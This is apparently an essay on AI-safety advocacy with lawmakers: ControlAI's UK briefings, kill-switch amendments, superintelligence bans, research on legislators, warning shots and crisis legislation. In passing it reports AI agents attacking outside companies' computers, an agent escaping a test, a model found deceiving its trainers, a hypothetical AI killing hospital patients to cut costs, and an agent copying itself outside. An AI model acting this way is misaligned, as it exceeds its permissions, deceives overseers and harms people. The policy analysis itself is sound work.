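The objections she heard were mostly about people and institutions. Some members suspected that chief executives were exaggerating to attract investors. She replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so she asked whether boards always prevent harm. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. That objection has probably become rarer since AI agents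 broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026.

Parliamentarians are polite, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind. García Martínez looks for actions, such as an introduction, an offer to host an event or a signature. ControlAI asks members to sign a short statement. In it, signatories cite the 2023 warning about extinction, say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers she had met had signed.

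Her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how the early briefings took too long to reach possible next steps. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what to do about the threat, since going home "very aware" would change nothing. She now mentions next steps much earlier. She had also expected to need different arguments for different parties, but found that a member's background and seniority mattered more. She advises against changing the message to please anyone.

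Finding the first supporters was the hardest part. Their number grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50, and then supporters began to bring in their colleagues. There is experimental evidence that legislators influence each other in this way. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer gave policy briefings to randomly chosen members of an American state legislature and found that their officemates also became more likely to support the bills.

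García Martínez wrote in February 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. However, the number of signatures was no longer growing faster. If a third of the first 70 or so people had signed by mid-May 2025, the total then was about 25. It passed 100 in December, a gain of roughly 11 a month. It was 112 in February, according to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026), and 125 in early May, so the gain had fallen to about five a month. The advisers may have already reached the members who were easiest to persuade. They were also spending more time on the last step, getting supporters to ask questions, hold debates and propose laws.

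In Canada, one person, Samuel Buteau, did all of this. lgonza and a co-author, who assessed ControlAI's work in May 2026, report that he met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says he briefed 34 of them in February 2026. The group has testified before four parliamentary committees, two in each house. Miotti (2026), its founder, says its work led to a series of hearings on AI risk, where the other witnesses included the head of MIRI and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. A committee can call witnesses without the government's agreement, so hearings are one of the quickest results a small team can get. Hearings put evidence on the record, but a government can ignore it.

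Buteau met about 11 lawmakers a month, while ControlAI's American staff, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people, met about two a month (18 members of Congress in about nine months). The American staff also briefed aides in more than 90 congressional offices, which took much of their time. A campaign that counts only meetings with elected members will therefore look slower in Washington than in Ottawa for the same effort.

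### What a signature costs

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories in Britain, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza and the co-author put the time taken at 16 months and the staff who worked on it at about three. Each signature therefore took

3 × 16 / 125 ≈ 0.4 person-months,

or about eight working days. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make it about 20 months and nearly 0.5 person-months. Counting all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees raises the figure to between 1.2 and 1.9, but many of them were working on publicity or on other countries.

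The assessment also reports that 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if each of ControlAI's just over 160 meetings had been with a different, unconvinced politician, that rate would give only about 78 signatures. More than a third of the 125 therefore probably came in some other way, such as by email or from people who had signed before they met an adviser. The rate also leaves out everyone who ignored the emails. If one in five of those invited accepted a meeting and 48.5% of them signed, about 10% of those invited would sign.

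lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Some ControlAI staff founded the group they belong to, Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI commented on a draft, but they published their figures, so anyone can check the conclusion. The last column below applies the same calculation to every campaign.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff working on politicians | Person-months per supporter |
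|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 0.4 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 0.3–0.5 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 1 year | 3–5 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 1–2 |
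| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 4–7 |
| Results UK, on global poverty | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 8–10 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Under 0.01 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 1 year | Unknown | Unknown |

ControlAI's cost per signature is good but not exceptional, since Zero Hour and the People's Pledge did about as well. The Big Ask signed up supporters faster, at nearly ten MPs a month compared with ControlAI's eight parliamentarians. The best argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and 61% of the public already supported an EU referendum when the People's Pledge started. By contrast, almost no politician anywhere had endorsed a warning about extinction from AI. Some of the other comparisons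 are unfair to the older groups, because Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network spent most of those years on continuing work with their members. Dividing all that time by a headcount makes them look wasteful.

The table also doesn't show whether the campaigns led to legislation. The Big Ask used two to five times as much staff time per supporter as ControlAI, and most of its supporters only signed a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little. But a climate bill was in the government's programme within 18 months of the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Zero Hour has almost twice as many parliamentary supporters as ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. The Big Ask had also mobilised about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and had the backing of over 100 organisations, and the main parties were competing to look green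 at the time.

### The debates, the amendment and the bill

ControlAI's supporters have raised superintelligence in Parliament many times. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on the risks of AI systems and one on an international moratorium. In the first, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in Britain. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the minister replied that experts disagreed about when superintelligence might arrive. The minister also described the work of the AI Security Institute, including up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control. The MP who opened a debate in December 2025 thanked two people from another group, PauseAI, for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

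One peer, Baroness Harding, suggested copying the inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology that the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in a laboratory, long before scientists could keep one alive that long. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. The case is encouraging because lawmakers acted before the technology existed, but the process took eight years, and no large company was competing to grow older embryos.

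The first attempt at legislation was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it in March 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The amendment would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if AI was contributing to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have needed equipment and regular drills to be able to carry out a shutdown order, and they could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures used to enforce it.

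The Commons considered the amendment along with many others on 16 June but did not vote on it. MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and then passed the bill. In September the government rejected a "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model was available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is reasonable for models that run abroad but weaker for those that run in British data centres, which are the cases the amendment covered.

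Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers any AI able to damage national security by subverting or getting around human authorities. It would restrict earlier steps towards such systems, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

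*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government had already said the bill was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill almost no parliamentary time. The bill's next stage was set for 13 November, but MPs apparently didn't debate it then, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, planned to use that debate to call for binding rules, though a backbench debate can't impose them.

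Meanwhile, the government had tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials find out how AI-related security incidents happen, and further regulations would follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based. The bill is not yet law, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December.

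Like the American order of June, the British amendment deals with a danger officials already understood, and is much narrower than what campaigners wanted. ControlAI may have helped by getting ministers used to questions about AI emergencies. But AI companies also disclosed several serious incidents that summer, and a new prime minister had given the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. The group's supporters are mostly backbenchers and peers, who can sign a statement but can't find parliamentary time for a bill. lgonza and a co-author found only about one recorded meeting between ControlAI and a minister, while the AI industry and its supporters had hundreds over the same period.

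### What experiments on legislators found

ControlAI's figures can't show how many of its signatories would have come to the same view without a briefing. Researchers can estimate this by choosing at random which legislators a group contacts and comparing them with the rest.

In one such experiment, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and others contained only general information. Some stressed ethics and others economic competition. The researchers measured how many legislators engaged with the material, for instance by clicking links or signing up for a webinar. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by about 30% compared with general information alone, which would mean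 an increase from, for example, 10 in 100 legislators to 13. Legislators were also at least as interested in ethics as in competition, which is useful for advocates who have been told that politicians care only about beating China.

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) measured how phone calls from constituents affected Michigan legislators' votes on a bill against bullying in schools. Constituents called a randomly chosen group of the legislature's 148 members and asked them to support the bill. The calls made members about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Among 74 legislators, that is about nine extra votes, enough to decide many close bills. But with only 148 people in the study, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller.

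Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), by contrast, found that professional lobbying had no detectable effect on whether legislators supported the advocacy groups' positions. *The Limits of Lobbying* describes their four experiments in two American state legislatures, in which the groups lobbied some randomly chosen legislators and not others.

These results are compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Clicking on a link takes a legislator almost no effort, and an email can easily make them curious without changing their vote. The Michigan calls came from people who could vote against the member at the next election, whereas a lobbyist mostly brings arguments that the member may have heard already. The bullying bill was also coming up for a vote, so members had to decide. Lobbyists normally concentrate on allies and undecided members. If an experiment makes them lobby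 opponents as well, the average effect will be smaller than the effect on the members they would have chosen.

Contact from constituents doesn't always work as well as it did in Michigan, judging by ControlAI's own figures. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with only 5 to 10 signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Politicians know that an email written with a campaign's online tool takes a minute to send. A phone call takes more effort, so it is a better sign that the caller will remember how the member voted. The emails also asked MPs to take up a new cause, and MPs could easily do nothing.

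*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses a different experiment to argue that no single meeting achieves much. Broockman and Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes very little, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that a half-hour meeting with a minister's busy chief of staff will do almost nothing by itself, and that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. He is probably right about the need for repetition, but a first briefing can change someone's view quite a lot when the subject is new to them. Doorstep campaigners usually raise subjects on which people already have firm opinions, whereas most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met had never thought about superintelligence. The next visitor may change their views back just as easily, which is another reason to meet them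 again.

An advocate with only enough staff for one kind of contact should choose it based on the aim. If nobody in the legislature has heard of the problem, emails and briefings are a low-effort way to find the few people who will take an interest. Once a bill is close to a vote, a hundred phone calls from constituents will probably influence legislators more than another briefing from the same adviser.

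### Whether to say "extinction" at once

Advocates disagree about how much to tell officials in the first meeting. Some raise the risk of human extinction immediately. Others begin with dangers that officials already accept, such as cyberattacks, and hope to discuss the larger ones later. The second approach overlaps with Whittlestone's advice to look for measures that also serve the government's existing aims, but advocates can follow that advice and still be open about what worries them most.

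When ControlAI first showed its statement to several MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez at times believed them, but the group kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. She concluded that a campaign should not give up its central message because of a handful of early opinions. Alfour recalls similar advice to focus on "current issues" and says it was wrong.

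They were wrong about whether politicians would sign, but the statement's wording makes signing easier than their account suggests. It says that scientists and chief executives have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It then praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and public services, and asks the government to do something it had already promised. A cautious MP could sign it without personally predicting that AI might kill everyone. lgonza and the co-author rate this as a demanding request, which it was for the first few people who signed, but signing was much safer by the hundredth signature.

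ControlAI is also less blunt in its legal drafting. The kill-switch amendment covers failures of computer networks, damage to essential services and large-scale harm to life. It doesn't mention extinction, and it mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of subjects for a half-yearly report. This is sensible, since a minister or a court can recognise a failed power grid more easily than a risk of extinction. A group can be frank in meetings and still ask for a law that people with other worries can support.

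Segerie thinks most organisations are too cautious. He says that almost all the think tanks that talk freely with him about existential risk obscure it in public, and admits that his own removed the page about risks from its website, which he now regrets. About ten groups once invited his organisation to join them in a submission to an international consultation. The submission named no risks, not even cyberattacks, because the groups feared officials would stop reading. After two weeks of argument, his organisation declined to sign and sent its own version.

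Segerie tried to show how common this silence is by counting words in the 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them and "takeover" in one. A reader later found that 108 submissions raised loss of control in different words. One of these, from MIRI, warned about systems that act in ways their developers cannot "reliably predict, audit, or correct". Segerie looked again and found that about nine submissions, or 0.6% of the total, discussed extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence.

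The corrected figures are weaker evidence of self-censorship than Segerie suggests. Most of the organisations that wrote to the UN work on subjects such as development, privacy or children's rights, and they probably left out extinction because they weren't thinking about it. The gap between 108 and nine is more interesting, because those 108 were at least worried about losing control. Some may have held back, while others may think people could lose control of AI without dying out. A confidential survey of the organisations could show why they left out extinction, which keyword counts can't.

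Some evidence supports starting with familiar concerns. Segerie cites a report by the group Seismic suggesting that people may come to worry about AI risk through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. He also accepts that an adviser need not always be completely blunt in a first meeting, particularly if the official could adopt a useful measure without understanding the worst risks. International institutions are often reluctant to admit groups they regard as pure advocates, so a think tank that wants a seat on a technical committee has more to lose from bluntness than ControlAI does.

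The main weakness of the gradual approach is that officials may never get past the first step. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Segerie found that ministers' staff in his meetings became more interested in cyberattacks but went no further. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that regulation passed for other reasons can make it harder to pass rules against extinction later. A government that has just spent two years on an AI cybersecurity law may feel it has dealt with AI. Officials who don't know why a rule exists are also less likely to defend it when a company complains about the cost.

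An adviser can reduce these risks by spending about two minutes early in the meeting explaining that serious scientists fear a loss of human control, and most of the rest on whatever the official is responsible for. The official then knows what the adviser thinks and won't feel deceived on reading it in a newspaper later. If a diplomat regards talk of AGI as American marketing, a scientist from the diplomat's own region may be a better person to raise the concern.

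### When the danger doesn't arrive on time

Candour can also damage an adviser's credibility years later. If an adviser tells a minister in 2026 that superintelligence could be three years away, and in 2029 AI is impressive but still under control, the minister may stop listening. Discussing *AI 2027*, a commenter on Segerie's essay argued that advocates who present one dramatic scenario as the danger will lose credibility if it doesn't come true.

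How much credibility they should lose depends on what they said. Suppose a minister starts out thinking it equally likely that the adviser is a good judge of the danger or a needless alarmist. If the alarmist is wrong, the chance of a disaster within three years is close to zero. The adviser says the chance is 20%, and three years pass safely. The minister's confidence in the adviser should then fall from 50% to

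0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

If the adviser had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. A few quiet years are weak evidence against a moderate warning but very strong evidence against a confident one. Ministers often forget the percentage and remember only that someone predicted a catastrophe, so it helps to put the number in writing.

In 1976, American health officials found a new swine flu at an army base and feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder, and the head of the government's disease control agency lost his job. Neustadt and Fineberg's study for the next administration, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised the experts for not giving decision-makers a clear estimate of how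 likely a pandemic was. Preparing a vaccine may still have been the right decision, but without that estimate the officials had no good way to explain why afterwards.

Segerie recommends that advocates publish predictions of specific events. The most useful predictions are about developments that would come well before a catastrophe and that anyone could check. In early 2026, for example, an adviser could have predicted that within a year an AI agent would break out of a test and attack an outside company. That happened in July, and a minister who had the prediction on file would have had a good reason to take the adviser's next one more seriously. An adviser who makes such predictions must also be willing to return to the same office and admit when one fails.

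## Preparing for the moment when governments are ready to act

After a serious AI incident, a minister's office may call an adviser within hours to ask what the government should do. Writing a law from scratch usually takes months, because lawyers have to fit it to existing statutes, agencies have to say whether they could carry it out, and sponsors have to find out who would vote against it. In a crisis, officials look for a draft that has already been through most of this, and they tend to edit the first workable one they find, which gives whoever wrote it a large say in the debate that follows.

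gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, argues that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine almost all the content of crisis legislation in the US Congress. American history mostly supports this, but prepared proposals don't always pass, and some of those that pass do harm.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow made Western governments wonder who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. According to Open Philanthropy, the country had more than 27,000 of them, over 600 tonnes of material for making more, and over a million people working at nuclear sites. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. One result was *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report by Ash Carter and his colleagues.

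Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his colleagues to brief Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, and Richard Lugar, an influential Republican. After the meeting, three of the senators' aides, who already had a similar plan, stayed behind with Carter and started drafting the bill.

That autumn, Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had proposed moving $1 billion from the defence budget into aid for the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November because few members wanted to vote for foreign aid during a recession. The new bill cost half as much and concentrated on weapons, allowing the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling them. The Senate passed it on 25 November by 86 votes to 8, and President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union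 dissolved.

Besides the 7,616 warheads, the programme had eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites by 2013. Some of these would have been eliminated anyway under arms treaties, though probably more slowly, because the new states were short of money. The report wasn't the only cause of the law, since the aides had started without it. But it gave the senators evidence to show their colleagues and put an expert in the room who could help write the text that day.

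An AI law would be harder to pass this way. Nunn and Lugar asked for money rather than regulation, no large industry opposed them, and the governments that held the weapons wanted the help.

### Three other laws with earlier origins

gabsherm's first example is the bank rescue of 2008, which the post traces to a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. There were actually two documents. In April 2008 Treasury officials wrote a confidential plan, nicknamed "Break the Glass", for buying $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks if the financial system came close to collapse. The three-page bill followed in September, five days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. It asked for $700 billion and would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

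Congress kept the sum and the basic idea but added oversight bodies and limits on executives' pay. The House voted the bill down on 29 September and passed a revised version four days later. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to put much of the money into bank shares instead, which the April plan had listed as an alternative. Preparation helped partly because officials had thought through options besides the one they first asked for, and they ended up needing one of those.

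The second example took much longer. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to rethink the country's defences against cyberattacks, and four of its members were sitting legislators. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a law requiring companies to report attacks, and it later turned many of them into draft legislation. Nine months later, the public learned that Russian hackers had broken into government networks through SolarWinds software. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law in March 2022. It requires companies that run essential services to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only once the federal cybersecurity agency finishes the detailed rules, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline.

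According to gabsherm, the government carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations within five years. Many of them passed in a defence bill that Congress had largely finished before it learned of the SolarWinds hack, so the commission succeeded at least as much because members of Congress sat on it as because of the crisis.

The USA PATRIOT Act shows how text prepared before a crisis can grant powers that reach well beyond it. President George W. Bush signed the Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Law enforcement had wanted some of its surveillance powers for years, and Congress had refused a few of them after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. One section let investigators demand "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism case. The government later relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. Another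 section let investigators delay telling people about a search. It applied to all crimes, and by 2013 fewer than 1% of requests to use it concerned terrorism.

| Law | Shock | Prepared beforehand | From shock to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | Coup attempt in Moscow | Aides' scheme, then the Harvard report | Under 4 months |
| PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 11 September attacks | Surveillance powers that officials had long wanted | 45 days |
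| Bank rescue, 2008 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | Treasury plan from April | 18 days |
| Cyber incident reporting, 2022 | SolarWinds hack | Solarium Commission's report | 15 months |

A shock and a draft are not always enough to pass a law. A table like this can't show that, because it contains only laws that passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Proposals for wider background checks on gun buyers had existed for over a decade, and around 90% of the public supported the idea. A bipartisan version got 54 votes in the Senate the following April, six short of the 60 it needed.

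gabsherm also points out that the bank rescue, the cyber law and the PATRIOT Act all came from relationships inside government. Nunn–Lugar is the only one of the four in which outsiders without official posts helped to write the bill, and they had a foundation president to introduce them.

### Whether events persuade people by themselves

Some people who worry about AI think this preparation matters less than it seems. They expect a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to change what governments are willing to do, and expect politicians to seek advice afterwards. Recent events partly support this view. ChatGPT led to the Bletchley summit within a year, and Claude Mythos Preview led to the American order of June 2026 within two months.

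Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, replies that a disaster persuades only people who already know what it would mean. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. By her account, a warning shot works when it meets three conditions:

1. It gives people information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
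2. They can quickly recognise it as that information.
3. It points to an appropriate next step.

To show what happens otherwise, she imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

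Experts can miss a warning too. Elmore recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree that they would want to stop everything if they caught a model deceiving its trainers. When an experiment at Anthropic found something like this, they argued about whether it was what they had feared.

Her theory is hard to test, because if an event changes someone's mind, she can always say that the person was prepared. One reader quotes a similar complaint by the writer Gwern, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Another reader, Stefan Torges, thinks political science supports the idea that shocks make large policy changes possible. He offers ChatGPT as an example, though he adds that little of the resulting policy lasted. He agrees with her that using such a moment takes a lot of preparation.

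People can also understand an event and draw the opposite lesson. ChatGPT led Elmore to leave her job and start a campaign, but it also led investors to put billions into building more powerful models. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore adds further conditions, including that people blame AI for the harm, that they turn against further development, and that well-placed advocates have a policy ready. The essay predicts that a government hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack would buy more AI for defence. It can also be unclear whether AI was involved. When the essay appeared, investigators had not confirmed whether AI played a part in a July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota.

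### September 2026

The cause of that summer's other incidents was clear because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed that their models had attacked outside computers. Some lawmakers called for rules. A resignation set off a broader reaction in September.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender reported that Coxon gave up his shares in the company to say so. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that Coxon was right, and other colleagues agreed in public. The warning was the researchers' interpretation of existing evidence and contained no new technical finding. Such an interpretation is roughly what Elmore says an event can't provide alone.

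Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. But the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

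The bill most likely to become law was the bipartisan one that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a day later that Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the commerce committee, had raised concerns. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" on 14 September, and the next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police".

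*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the 16th there was almost no chance of a law before the election. Republican senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent that day for a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He thought nothing larger was possible.

A week later, Thune explained the impasse in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). His bill would let companies choose whether the government tests a model before release, but Democrats wanted to make the tests compulsory. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power. On the 29th, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill.

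Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, had meanwhile introduced a much tougher bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a federal agency to enforce both. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

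That same day, 29 September, the leaders of the main AI companies had lunch at the White House and signed a one-page agreement with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to work on keeping their systems from hacking others in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

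The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. By the end of December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they must also publish a plan for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (CFi.CN, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and board reviews are due that month too, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

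### Why the promises came before a law

Congress did not lack proposals. Several bills existed before Coxon resigned, and their sponsors used the alarm to promote them:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Existed before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Yes, since 2025 |
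| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety plans; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Powerful models need an off switch, and Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Yes |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Developers assess, report and reduce serious risks | In part: it built on a bill from the last Congress |
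| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | No, introduced that month |

ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, lists three more: a bill on reporting AI incidents, one on AI security from the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz, and a proposal to override state AI laws.

The president and the companies used none of these texts. It isn't clear who drafted the accord, but its main ideas were familiar. Illinois had required yearly outside audits since July, at least on paper, and Amodei had asked for compulsory tests and audits in June. The accord kept the auditors but left out the regulator, the penalties and the power to stop a release.

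Speed explains part of this. A law needed 60 senators, a majority in the House and the president's signature, while the accord needed only the president and six companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, so both the White House and the companies had a reason to act before the election. Trump also wanted the companies to lead. Thune thought the president wasn't "really dug in" against safeguards but preferred to leave them to the industry. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. The donation may have helped the companies get a hearing, though Trump had already opposed most limits on AI.

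The Senate draft also wasn't ready. Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", but in late September the two parties still disagreed about compulsory testing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. That power would have been much weaker if companies could refuse the tests that show which models are dangerous. Advocates could hardly have changed the House's calendar or the president's mind, but they might have helped by working out a compromise on testing in the spring, such as compulsory tests for a short list of abilities.

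It is too early to call September a failure. The cyber reporting law passed 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public, and a law that followed the July incidents at the same pace would pass in October 2027. The accord could help or hinder such a law. Companies that already employ outside auditors have less reason to oppose a law requiring audits, and the accord mentions future "laws or regulations". But David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, has presented the accord as proof that the companies are taking responsibility, and a senator who dislikes regulation can now say the same. Advocates will have better evidence in January, when they can check whether each company has named its auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company will read the results.

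### Draft text in several strengths

Nobody can know in advance how much a legislature will accept, so it helps to have more than one version of a bill. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto outside computers and keeps running for a week before anyone stops it. An advocate could have three texts ready, each a few pages long:

| Version | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Developers must report any such escape within 24 hours, whether or not it did harm | Review after three years |
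| Medium | An agency can also suspend the model for 30 days, and the company can appeal to a court | After two years |
| Strong | Developers must also stop training more capable models until an agency accepts their containment measures | After six months, unless the legislature renews it |

Let the three versions be worth 10, 40 and 100 units. After such an event, suppose there is a 10% chance that the legislature will pass nothing, a 50% chance that it will go no further than the weak version, a 30% chance that it will go as far as the medium one, and a 10% chance that it will pass the strong one. An advocate with only the weak text can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. With only the medium text, the figure is 0.4 × 40 = 16, and with only the strong text it is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With all three, and a correct reading of the mood, it is

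0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 27 units.

The danger is that legislators who would have passed something stronger see the weak version and settle for it. If this happens half the time, the expected value falls to

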